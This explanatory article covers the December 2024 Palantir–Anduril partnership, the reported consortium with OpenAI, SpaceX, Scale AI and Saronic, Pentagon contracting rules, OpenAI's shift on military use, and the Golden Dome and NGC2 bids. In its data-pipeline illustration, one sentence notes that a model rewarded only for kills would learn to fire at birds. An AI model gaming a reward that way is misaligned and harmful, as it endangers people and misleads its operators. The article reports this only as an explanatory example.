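# The Anduril and Palantir defense consortium and its AI partners

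## The companies before December 2024: people, investors and aims

Palantir and Anduril are American companies that sell software and weapons to the military. In December 2024 they announced a partnership that they called a consortium. Reporters soon used the word for a wider group of technology companies that were reportedly planning joint bids for Pentagon work. In 2026 they also used it for a third group, the companies building command software for the Golden Dome missile defense program. Pentagon contracting officials use "consortium" in a narrower sense, and whether any of these groups fits it depends on who signs with the government and who is responsible for the work.

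### How the Pentagon buys

A prime contractor is a company that holds a contract directly with the government. It can hire subcontractors, but *Subpart 9.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, lets officials hold the prime contractor fully responsible for performance, regardless of its agreements with subcontractors. In Washington, "the primes" means the few largest prime contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX (formerly Raytheon).

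Newer technology companies often work outside that rulebook, through other transaction agreements. Congress first allowed these in 1989 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later extended them to the whole department. Officials and the company negotiate the terms of each agreement from scratch. Pentagon commitments under such agreements for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). A company that wins a prototype agreement in competition and completes the prototype can move to production without competing again. Losing bidders generally have no right to protest as they could over an ordinary contract, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022).

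Moving this fast leaves the government knowing less about costs. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined in 2025, ten planned to go back to standard contracts for production, and officials said one reason was to get more insight into contractors' costs.

The Pentagon can use a prototype agreement only if it meets one of four conditions, usually that a "nontraditional" contractor participates significantly. A nontraditional contractor is any company that, for at least the past year, has not worked on a defense contract under the full federal cost-accounting standards, so even a company as large and old as Microsoft qualifies.

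The headline figure for a Pentagon deal is usually its ceiling, the most the government may spend. The Congressional Research Service's *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity Contracts* (2024) describes a common type of open-ended contract in which an agency promises to buy only a small minimum and then places orders as needs arise. Only that minimum and the orders commit money, so the total can be far below the ceiling. The Army's production agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $21.9 billion, but the Army cut the program back after technical trouble and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

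Companies that want to work together on a bid have a few ways to do it:

| Form | Who signs with the government | Who answers for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture or partnership | The venture, acting as the prime contractor | The venture; its legal form decides how far the parent companies share liability |
| Prime-led team | The prime alone | The prime, including for its subcontractors' work |
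| Managed consortium | Usually a management organization, which passes each project to a member | The member that takes the project; other members take on no obligation |
| Self-formed consortium | One member on behalf of all, or every member | Those whom the agreement binds, on the terms they negotiate |

Pentagon officials normally use "consortium" to mean a managed consortium. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) describes a consortium as a relationship between a government sponsor and a collection of companies, nonprofits and universities in one field of technology. These consortia are large. The one for aviation and missiles had 1,262 members in GAO's 2025 count. Joining creates few ties among members. The membership agreement of Advanced Technology International (ATI, 2026), which manages many of these consortia, states that members are independent contractors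 who cannot take on obligations for one another and are expressly not partners or a joint venture.

A self-formed consortium, in which a few companies join to meet a particular need, is closer to what newspaper readers would picture. Such consortia are rare, at least at DARPA, whose officials told GAO that they made awards to them in the 1990s and had not done so since. The members typically signed memoranda with one another first, and then either all signed with the government or chose one member to do so. Two companies that only announce that they will cooperate have taken neither step. They may still form an ordinary prime-led team later, provided that they disclose it, and antitrust law applies whichever form they choose.

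### Palantir, Anduril and the ruling of 2016

Palantir sells software that combines scattered data and lets people search it for patterns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019), its founders sought spy agencies and the military as customers from the beginning, when most start-ups were focused on consumers, and in 2005 they took an early investment from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. Police forces, banks and healthcare companies later became customers too. Palantir's main platforms are Foundry, for organizing an institution's data, and AIP, for building AI applications. The military's Maven Smart System, which officers use for tasks including intelligence and targeting, runs on Palantir's platform.

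Anduril is younger than Palantir and builds hardware. Palmer Luckey, who had co-founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, started it in 2017 with Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens and others. It makes autonomous weapons, and its Lattice software connects sensors, vehicles and weapons. *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026) describes how the company develops products with its own money before it has a military buyer, while a traditional contractor would wait for the government to fund a design. Anduril's products overlap with Palantir's in command and control, the systems commanders use to see what is happening and direct their forces, though Anduril came to that market from drones and sensors and Palantir from databases.

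Both companies benefited from a lawsuit that Palantir brought before Anduril existed. In December 2015 the Army invited bids for the next version of its battlefield intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System. It wanted a single contractor to develop the software and did not allow bids offering a finished commercial product. Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims in 2016, basing its argument on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. That law requires an agency to do market research and then determine whether commercial products meet its needs, or could do so if the products were modified or the agency reasonably changed its requirements.

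Palantir had repeatedly told the Army that such products existed. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), the court thought the Army had researched only development projects, as though it had already made up its mind. In October 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had "properly and sincerely complied" with the law. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in September 2018, according to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

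The ruling got Palantir considered but did not win it a contract. In March 2018 the Army picked Palantir and Raytheon to supply rival systems, let soldiers try both, and a year later chose Palantir. Industry experts told reporters that no Silicon Valley software company had led a formal Pentagon program with its own line of funding before. Defense News' *Palantir who successfully sued the Army just won a major Army contract* (2019) reports that the contract was worth up to $876 million over ten years, though the first order was only $20 million and Raytheon could still compete for later ones. The case shows how a newcomer can break in by forcing a comparison with the incumbent. But it may not have changed the Army's habits everywhere. Eight years after the ruling, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was still calling the preference for commercial products the most violated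 law in the land.

### Shared people and shared money

Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir and provided Anduril's initial funding. Stephens and Schimpf both worked at Palantir before helping to found Anduril, and Stephens is also a partner at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm.

Founders Fund continued to back Anduril, leading its $2.5 billion round in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital led the next round, at $61 billion. At the time of the 2024 partnership, investors valued Palantir far more highly than Anduril. Anduril's valuation that August was $14 billion, while Palantir's market value in December was about $174 billion, more than that of any of the established defense contractors with which Sankar compared it.

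A common investor makes cooperation between two companies easier to arrange, but it is weak evidence that any particular cooperation exists. Evidence of that has to come from bids and contracts. A venture firm with minority stakes in two companies can introduce their managers, press for a deal, and sometimes veto a sale or a new issue of shares. It may hold board seats, although US antitrust law restricts one person from serving on the boards of two competitors. It cannot sign a bid for either company, and the directors it appoints owe their duties to each company separately. Thiel had more influence than that at Palantir, where he chaired the board, but that position gave him no authority over Anduril. A common shareholder also does not make two companies a team under the purchasing rules, which require an agreement between them.

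### The shared case for reform, and the reply

The people who run these companies also agree on what is wrong with the Pentagon, and they published their views at length before they became partners. The fullest statement is Sankar's treatise *The Defense Reformation*, dated October 31, 2024, which he later attached to his Senate testimony (Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). It sets out 18 theses, in imitation of Martin Luther, most of which follow from the first.

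The Pentagon, Sankar argues, is a monopsony, a market with one buyer. Because suppliers have nowhere else to go, the buyer can load them with detailed requirements, and it often pays them their costs plus a fee, which rewards slowness. Companies with better options leave. Those that stay come to resemble their customer. Sankar dates the break to 1993, when the secretary of defense told the heads of the industry over dinner that many of their companies would not survive the post-Cold War budget cuts; 51 primes have since become five. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he writes, only 6 percent of defense spending went to companies that did nothing but defense, and the share is now 86 percent. (The note under his chart is more modest. The figures cover the budget for major weapon systems, which is only part of what the Pentagon buys.)

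Sankar's remedy is competition, above all inside the government. He wants military services to run overlapping programs, and regional commanders to control some of the purchasing budget, so that program offices have to compete for their business. He thinks even 5 percent of the budget would be enough. He also wants companies to risk their own capital on research instead of charging it to the taxpayer. His favorite example is SpaceX, which by his account developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. The example is especially favorable to his argument, because a rocket company can also launch commercial satellites, a second market that a torpedo maker lacks. Sankar does accept, though, that paying costs plus a fee may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier.

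Anduril's managers had made a similar argument two years earlier in a mission document, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*. They traced the trouble further back, to Robert McNamara, who as secretary of defense in the early 1960s introduced a planning and budgeting system built for efficiency and predictability. According to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), they called it arguably the most influential defense reform ever enacted. Schimpf (2023), Anduril's chief executive, told a House committee that tinkering with the existing system would not succeed and that the Pentagon had to use market principles. On December 5, 2024, the day before the partnership with Palantir became public, Brose (2024), Anduril's strategy chief, warned another House committee in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* that the industrial base was falling behind rival powers and advances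 in cheap robotics and AI.

The third text, *The Technological Republic* by Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, came out in February 2025. Karp and Zamiska write for engineers more than procurement officials. They argue that Silicon Valley wasted its talent on consumer products and owes a debt to the country that made its success possible.

Sankar focuses on changing how the Pentagon behaves as a customer, Anduril's managers on production, and Karp and Zamiska on changing what engineers think is worth doing. Sankar also wants prime contractors to have commercial businesses, both to subsidize military research and to prove that they can compete. Palantir easily meets that standard, but Anduril, its future partner, does not obviously meet it, since its founders set out to build technology for defense and security. Sankar still names Luckey and Schimpf among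 the exceptional founders whom the system should unleash.

All these authors would profit from the reforms they propose. The Australian defense analyst Michael Shoebridge (2024), who largely agrees with the diagnosis, writes in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, "has a dog in the fight". Investors have the same interest. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in Anduril, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) blame "Soviet-style central planning" for the Pentagon's troubles in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*. This is Sankar's argument almost word for word. An interested party can still be right, as Palantir was when it won in court in 2016.

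A more serious objection to the theory is that a lone buyer can be weak as well as too powerful, so strengthening its suppliers may not help. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* explains that monopsony and contractor power exist side by side when the government relies on a few suppliers, lacks the technical data for what it has bought, or cannot credibly move the work elsewhere. Fair competition for the first contract therefore does little to protect the buyer, which needs real alternatives for as long as it uses the system.

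Sankar and his critics disagree about vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier because switching costs too much). He thinks trying to prevent it through design is futile, because nobody can specify the right architecture before anyone has built anything. He would have several companies build at once, require their systems to work together from the start, and use contract terms to handle the remaining risks. He sees the worry that a company might switch off its software in wartime as an excuse for shutting out commercial firms. But the Pentagon's own acquisition university warns that giving an open-ended contract to a single company raises the risk of lock-in, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sankar's approach depends on competition between several companies, so it is weaker if the likeliest rivals bid together. Five weeks after he published his theses, Palantir and Anduril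 announced that they would work together.

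## December 2024: two partnerships and a reported consortium

Two days before its announcement with Palantir, Anduril announced a separate partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Financial Times later treated both deals as the start of a larger group.

### December 4: Anduril and OpenAI

Anduril and OpenAI agreed to work on the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones, which have to detect a flying object, judge whether it is dangerous, and respond in time. Anduril announced that the partners would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations, then explore how the models could pull together urgent information and reduce the burden on human operators. They did not commit to a specific product or date. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* reported that they did not disclose financial terms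 either, and suggested a link between the partnership and a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would gather and organize battlefield data.

An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's technology would help make the mass of incoming data usable, so that operators and analysts could assess threats faster and more accurately. By that account, the language model would advise a person, who would then decide, but the companies did not specify where the model's role would end.

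Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies would have been an obstacle to the Anduril deal, because they banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. That month OpenAI rewrote the page and dropped the ban on military use, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new version kept a general rule against harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, but declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons "narrowly defined". She considered that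 distinction disingenuous, because a command-and-control system is part of the weapon it directs. The Anduril deal was close to the case she described, since it was to put OpenAI's models into Lattice.

In October, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published its own position. The company barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and said two of its teams would formally review each proposed national security use. Its examples of acceptable work were cyber defense, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, research with national laboratories, and perhaps later logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. They did not include air defense. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and shooting down a piloted aircraft can kill someone, so the Anduril deal fits the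 October rule only if defense counts as an exception.

The exception seems to have been in place by December. In *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz*, Somerville and Seetharaman (2024) described the remaining ban as one on *offensive* weapons and reported that OpenAI's technology would not go into Anduril's other weapons systems. They called the agreement OpenAI's deepest involvement yet with the Defense Department and its first with a commercial weapons maker. That year OpenAI also added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and recruited Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon official, to build a national security policy team.

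OpenAI's models already had a route to military customers through Palantir. In August 2024 Palantir and Microsoft announced that Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, would offer GPT-4 and other models inside Palantir's AIP on Microsoft's secret and top-secret government clouds, once the responsible agencies approved the services. The uses they listed included logistics, contracting and action planning. But demand was uncertain. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Microsoft’s new alliance and Anduril’s sky-high $14 billion valuation* that agencies still had to buy the service and that the armed forces disagreed about generative AI. The Space Force had paused its use, while the Army was reportedly more open.

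In November, OpenAI's rival Anthropic also partnered with Palantir, making the Claude 3 and 3.5 models available to defense and intelligence agencies through AIP, on a version of Amazon's cloud accredited for secret data. The companies proposed that agencies use Claude to review documents, find patterns in large amounts of data and inform urgent decisions, which officials would still make themselves. By December, two competing AI companies had models on Palantir's platform, and neither had needed to join a bidding group. The Anduril agreement went further in that OpenAI and Anduril planned to train models on Anduril's own data for use in air defense, whereas Palantir's customers would mostly use general-purpose models for analysis and administration.

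OpenAI employees began objecting on internal forums the day the deal became public. The Washington Post reviewed their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarized its reporting. Some employees doubted that OpenAI could confine the technology to defense against drones, and asked how the company would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Some employees supported the deal.

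OpenAI's leaders replied that the work covered only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments need advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees countered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

The leaders' second argument is a reason to work with the military at all, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can limit how the military uses the result. The employees had a point about that limit. Anduril listed crewed aircraft alongside drones among the threats that troops face when it announced the deal. A model that sorts radar tracks well for a defender could do the same for an attacker, and Lattice connects to both defensive and offensive weapons. The restriction therefore depended on the contract and on someone enforcing it. The companies promised "robust oversight" without saying who would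 carry it out. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (2026), Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that AI companies keep such policies vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve their options.

The objections did not stop the work, whereas Google had given up a Pentagon contract some years earlier after its employees protested. In June 2025, the month OpenAI won its first formal Pentagon contract, Lovelace (2025) described it as still working with Anduril. OpenAI's military work also moved beyond the limit to defense that the leaders had set in December 2024. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI was working with two companies that were competing to build software for swarms of military drones. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that its technology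 would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no part in flying the drones or choosing targets, which would limit the technology's role but not restrict it to defense.

### December 6: the two-company partnership

The partnership with Palantir was broader and concerned data more than any one weapon. The two companies shared founders and investors and were already working together on the Army's TITAN, a truck-mounted ground station that uses AI to help find targets. In an ordinary contracting arrangement, Palantir was the prime contractor, with a $178 million contract for ten prototypes, and Anduril was one of its subcontractors.

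In their joint announcement, Anduril and Palantir described two problems. The first is that sensors, vehicles and weapons in the field produce enormous amounts of data, and the military throws most of the useful part away. The companies wrote of exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) "evaporating", but gave no source for the figure. The second problem is that the military has no secure way to turn the data it does keep into working AI at scale. American companies build leading models but struggle to get them into military systems.

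Their answer was a pipeline that starts and ends in the field. The companies gave no worked example, so the drone example here is an illustration. Suppose a radar at an air base picks up a small object approaching. The radar produces a track, a series of timestamped positions and speeds.

1. **Collecting and keeping the data.** Lattice connects to the radar, including one that another manufacturer built. It runs with Menace, Anduril's line of portable computers and communications equipment for use in the field. An operator looks at the track and a camera image, decides that the object is a hostile drone, and jams it. Today the record might disappear within hours. In the pipeline, the equipment keeps the track, along with what the operator did and whether it worked.

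2. **Moving the data to the government.** Lattice passes data between machines over a shared network and sends them back to government enclaves, which are closed, secured computing environments. If the base has lost its connection, the track has to wait. Anduril designed for this: when Oracle (2024) agreed that September to pair its cloud with Menace, the two companies planned for command posts both with and without a connection.

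3. **Preparing the data.** In the enclave, developers use AIP to structure and label the records. Somebody marks the track as a hostile quadcopter, and it joins thousands of others, including birds and friendly aircraft. The companies intended this to work at every level of classification, up to programs that only a short list of people may know about.

4. **Training a model.** AIP supports two methods. In imitation learning, the model learns to do what experienced operators did when they saw similar tracks, so it also picks up their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own decisions, usually in a simulation, and receives a score for the results. Much then depends on the scoring. If the score rewards every object shot down and ignores false alarms, the model will learn to fire at birds.

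5. **Putting the model to use.** The finished model goes into systems that the military already has. In Lattice, it might flag the next drone a few seconds earlier and suggest which sensor to point at it. In the Maven Smart System, an officer at a distant headquarters might see that the drone was one of six launched from the same valley that week. Records of these new encounters go back to the start, and developers retrain the model.

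Anduril would handle the field end, where machines sense and act, and Palantir would handle the cloud and the headquarters. The Pentagon was also paying for much of this separately. DefenseScoop's *Palantir, Anduril form new alliance to merge AI capabilities for defense customers* reported that Anduril had received the $100 million agreement for field data the same week, and that Palantir had won a $480 million contract for Maven earlier in the year. The partners wrote that work could begin at once because their combined platform was already in use inside their own companies and under government contracts, which they did not name. The new elements appear to have been the connection between the two companies' products and a commitment to sell the result as one system.

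The announcement left out most of what a buyer would want to know. Anduril and Palantir did not say whether they had formed a joint venture, signed a teaming agreement or only exchanged promises, so nobody could tell which of them would sign a future contract or answer for the work. They gave no price. (Even the standard legal warning to investors at the end concerned something else, Palantir's move to the Nasdaq stock exchange.)

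They also did not specify who would own the data and the trained models. The government has custody of data in a government enclave, but custody does not determine whether a contractor may reuse the data to improve a product it sells elsewhere. Ownership of the models is harder to settle, because the model in the illustration would draw on the Army's radar tracks, its operators' decisions, an outside developer's code and Palantir's training tools. If the Army could not move that model to a competitor's system, it would face vendor lock-in. Anduril and Palantir did promise a platform for applications "that anyone can build". Other developers could add applications, but they would be building on Palantir's and Anduril's software, which is less open than a system in which that software could be replaced.

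That week, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced a bill to require open competition for Pentagon AI and data contracts worth at least $50 million a year, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense tech firms establish AI-focused consortium* (2024). The bill would also have required the Pentagon's AI office to protect government data used to build or run military AI, especially where a company stores them next to its own. Warren and Schmitt were targeting large cloud and AI suppliers in general and did not write the bill in response to the partnership. Still, its two main provisions address how rivals could compete and what would happen to the data, both of which Anduril and Palantir had left open.

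The companies ended by saying that they expected to bring in other partners with "unique contributions to make". They named none.

### December 22: the Financial Times report

Sixteen days later the Financial Times reported that Palantir and Anduril were in talks with about a dozen competitors to form a consortium that would bid jointly for government work. The story, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Palantir partners with leading defence and tech companies*, named four of the other companies: OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceX, the autonomous boat builder Saronic, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. The group planned to announce agreements with several companies as early as January.

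The newspaper attributed the list of companies to several unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and the group's aims to unnamed people involved in setting it up. One spoke of providing "a new generation of defence contractors". Another said that the group would supply the government more efficiently by using products from some of Silicon Valley's most valuable companies. The reporters saw it as an attempt to take a larger share of the $850 billion defense budget from the prime contractors. A more modest description from inside the project was "aligning industry" to carry out the Pentagon's technical priorities and solve its most serious software problems. That could mean bidding jointly or just making products work together.

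Anduril, OpenAI and Scale AI declined to comment. Palantir, SpaceX and Saronic did not respond. No company confirmed the plan, and none denied it.

The report deserves some trust because several people spoke to the newspaper, at least some of them from inside the effort, and Anduril and Palantir had already said publicly that they wanted more partners. But people who are building a group have reasons to make it sound large and close to completion, particularly while other companies are still deciding whether to join. The companies' public statement also supports only part of the report. On December 6, Anduril and Palantir had invited others to contribute to a data and AI platform, which a company can do without joining a bid, as Anthropic had with Claude. A joint bid needs an agreement on who signs and who is liable. The Financial Times reported no such agreement and did not identify a contract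 that the group meant to bid for.

Headlines made the plan sound more settled. The Irish Times reported in its headline that Palantir was partnering with the other companies, and in the line below that Palantir and Anduril were "creating" a consortium that "includes" SpaceX and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Palantir, Anduril in Tech Group Seeking Pentagon Jobs, FT Says* (2024) also placed the two companies in a group, but its first sentence described them as only in talks to form one. Even the Financial Times's text made the two earlier deals sound slightly firmer than the companies had. It described AIP and Lattice as having been integrated that month, when the companies had written that they were joining them. It also said that Anduril had combined its drone defenses with OpenAI's models to work jointly on government contracts, which Anduril and OpenAI had described as something to explore.

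The agreements that companies had confirmed by December 22 were therefore narrower than the headlines suggested. Anduril had agreed to work with OpenAI on drone defense and with Palantir on data and software. OpenAI had not announced that it would join a group with Palantir and Anduril, although its models could reach Palantir's customers through Microsoft. The newspaper reported talks with SpaceX, Scale AI and Saronic but no completed deals. The wider membership, the joint bids and the January announcement were still plans, known only from anonymous sources.

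## 2025: joint bids for Golden Dome and the Army's command network

According to the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, the consortium would announce its first agreements as early as January 2025. There is no public record that it announced any in 2025, or that any company called off the plan. The talks may have failed, or the companies may have found it easier to cooperate one project at a time. Several of them worked together in 2025, but only in groups of two or three, and the AI companies also sold to the Pentagon without Palantir or Anduril.

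### The AI companies' own contracts

Scale AI was the first of the reported members to lead a joint project. On March 5 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, chose it to build a prototype called Thunderforge, which would help headquarters plan military campaigns. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI would supply software agents, Anduril its Lattice software, and Microsoft its language models. The first users would be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Their planners divide forces and supplies across a whole theater, and the system would let them test a plan in simulations and war games before choosing it, according to Defense One (2025).

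Thunderforge brought together two companies from the Financial Times story, but its team did not closely match the group described there. Palantir was not a named partner, and the team included Microsoft, which the newspaper had not mentioned. With Scale AI in charge, it looked like an ordinary team under a prime contractor. The Defense Innovation Unit did not disclose the contract's value.

On June 16, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded OpenAI its own prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The work was due to finish in July 2026. Breaking Defense thought this short schedule set the deal apart from other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their money over a decade and guarantee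 little of it.

OpenAI and the Pentagon emphasized different uses. OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members and their families, data on weapons programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The Pentagon's announcement covered "warfighting" as well as administration, and an unnamed official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*) that the military needed AI agents to increase its "lethality". OpenAI replied that its policies still barred anyone from using its models to develop or use weapons. It also conceded that the applications were yet to be determined, so the agreement did not settle the question its employees had raised in December about where supporting a weapon ends and using it begins. An OpenAI spokesperson added that the project could lead to a production agreement, which might not require another competition under the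 rules for prototypes.

In July the same office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI's award was worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The Pentagon was now buying directly from four rival model makers. A company with its own agreement had little need to join a bidding group, although it might still rely on Palantir or a cloud company to reach classified networks.

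OpenAI's award also raised a question about influence, because its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had joined the Army Reserve a few days earlier. DefenseScoop noted that he would serve in Detachment 201, a new unit for technology executives. An executive in uniform may learn what the Army plans to buy and may steer it toward the kind of product his employer sells. The Pentagon generally justifies such closeness by saying it needs the expertise. The official who discussed the OpenAI award called access to the company's "top tier talent" critical, though that remark was about the contract, not the detachment. The timing by itself is weak evidence of favoritism, since the Pentagon's AI office, not the Army, made the award, and the same office gave awards to three competitors within a month.

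### The Golden Dome bid

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, later called Golden Dome, in his first week back in office. On April 17, Reuters' *Musk's SpaceX is frontrunner to build Trump's Golden Dome missile shield* reported that SpaceX was working with Palantir and Anduril on a bid to build key parts of it. This bid was the closest thing to the reported consortium. According to the article, six people familiar with the matter considered the three companies frontrunners, and the companies had pitched their plan in meetings with senior officials.

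The plan called for 400 to more than 1,000 satellites to detect missiles, keep track of them and work out whether they were heading for the United States. Planners call this the custody layer. A separate fleet of about 200 satellites, armed with missiles or lasers, would attack the incoming missiles, but the sources did not expect the SpaceX group to work on those weapons. SpaceX estimated that preliminary engineering and design of the custody layer alone would cost $6 billion to $10 billion. Palantir's and Anduril's contributions were much less clear.

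SpaceX had its own rockets, had launched hundreds of spy satellites in five years, and could adapt some recent prototypes for the project. But one source said that SpaceX and its partners had "never had to deliver on an entire system" on which the country's defense would depend. More than 180 companies had expressed interest in the project, and people familiar with the established contractors expected Northrop Grumman, Boeing and RTX to play large parts.

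The most contentious part of the proposal was how the government would pay. SpaceX suggested that the government subscribe to SpaceX's part of the system, while SpaceX kept ownership of the satellites. Two of Reuters' sources thought this could speed up the work by avoiding some purchasing procedures without breaking any rule, but that it could also lock the government in, with little control over later development or prices. Some Pentagon officials shared this concern. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who later took charge of Golden Dome, was discussing whether SpaceX should own and operate its part. The alternatives were for the government to do both, or to own the satellites and hire contractors to run them.

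*The Golden Dome as a Service*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats a subscription as a serious option. It points out that the military already buys all its space launches as a commercial service and has rented satellite communications since the 1960s. If the government pays for a result instead of owning the satellites, it can write improvements into the contract rather than having to make the upgrades itself. The paper also argues that companies free of procurement rules move faster. SpaceX announced Starlink, its satellite internet network, in 2015, opened a trial service in 2020, and had nearly 8,000 satellites in orbit by 2025. The Space Development Agency, which the Pentagon had set up to move quickly, had 27 in May 2025 and expected to have about 170 by that October. CSIS found no clear legal barrier to buying even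 interceptors this way, as long as a government employee decided when to fire.

The comparison with Starlink is fairly weak because Starlink sells internet access to the public. Many customers share its costs, and SpaceX had a reason to build it whatever the Pentagon did. Missile tracking has one obvious customer. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that allied governments might subscribe too, but they would hardly amount to a consumer market. The United States would then be a lone buyer facing a lone seller, and it would have little leverage at renewal because it cannot go a day without missile warning. If the government owned the satellites, the Pentagon could at least hire someone else to run them, but as a subscriber it would have to wait for a competitor to launch a new fleet.

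Musk responded to the Reuters story by writing "This is not true", without specifying which part he meant. In another post that month, he wrote that SpaceX had "not tried to bid for any contract in this regard" and would rather concentrate on Mars, but would help if the president asked. *Elon Musk denies SpaceX is the frontrunner* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes both posts. The second post is compatible with much of what Reuters reported, because a company can present a plan to officials before a formal competition opens. Palantir and Anduril did not respond to Reuters' questions.

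Musk was then both chief executive of SpaceX and an adviser to the president, in charge of cutting government spending. He had also spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. One of Reuters' sources said officials felt they had to defer to him because of his government role. On May 1, 42 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general to review the process. In their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2025), they cited the criminal law against officials taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, and asked for an account of any role that Musk, his government team or SpaceX employees had played in setting requirements or awarding contracts.

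The members also objected to the subscription. They said the Congressional Budget Office had once found that a similar plan to lease aircraft for the Air Force would cost billions of dollars more than buying them. They also feared that Musk could decide when the government had access to the satellites, as he had allegedly done with Starlink in Ukraine. The inspector general's office confirmed that it was reviewing the letter, according to KSL's *Democratic lawmakers call for review of Musk's role in Golden Dome*. There is no public record of an investigation or a finding.

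Events at the Pentagon's testing office added to the suspicion. At the end of April, the office put Golden Dome on the list of programs whose tests it would oversee, as the law requires for major weapons. Officials told Natasha Bertrand of CNN that Musk's cost-cutting team asked the office for a meeting days after that, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon ordered deep cuts there. The timing is troubling, but it does not establish why Hegseth made the cuts.

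The same case is harder to make about Palantir and Anduril, neither of which had anyone in a position like Musk's. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave $400,000 to Trump's 2024 campaign and hosted fundraisers. At Palantir, Peter Thiel had been a large donor in 2016 but had stepped back by 2020, and the chief executive, Alex Karp, gave $360,000 to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign and then supported Kamala Harris.

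Trump and Musk fell out publicly on June 5, and by July the administration was courting Amazon's satellite business, Project Kuiper, along with Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that officials had begun looking for alternatives before the quarrel because they did not want to depend on one company for so much of the shield. SpaceX remained ahead, mainly because no other company could match its launches, but officials planned to seek bids for each later launch separately.

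The proposal is not known to have led to a joint contract for the three companies. In 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion agreement for satellites that track airborne targets, with the first constellation due by 2028. The work is related, but Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* does not identify it as the custody layer of the 2025 plan. The Space Force did not name Palantir or Anduril or specify who would own the satellites. It promised further awards to other companies and wrote that it would not rely on a single provider.

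### Team Anduril

Palantir and Anduril had more success with their joint bid to the Army. On July 18, 2025, the Army awarded a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. The program is meant to replace separate systems for intelligence, command and artillery with one that soldiers can use from a tablet. The 4th Infantry Division would try it first.

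The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) divides the system into four layers. The transport layer carries data between units, and the infrastructure layer provides the computing. Above them, a shared data layer combines information that the old systems kept separate. Soldiers use the top layer, which consists of applications such as a map of friendly units or a tool for directing artillery. Because all the applications draw on the same data, the Army can in principle replace any of them without rebuilding the rest. Replacing the data layer would be harder, which gives its supplier more leverage over the Army.

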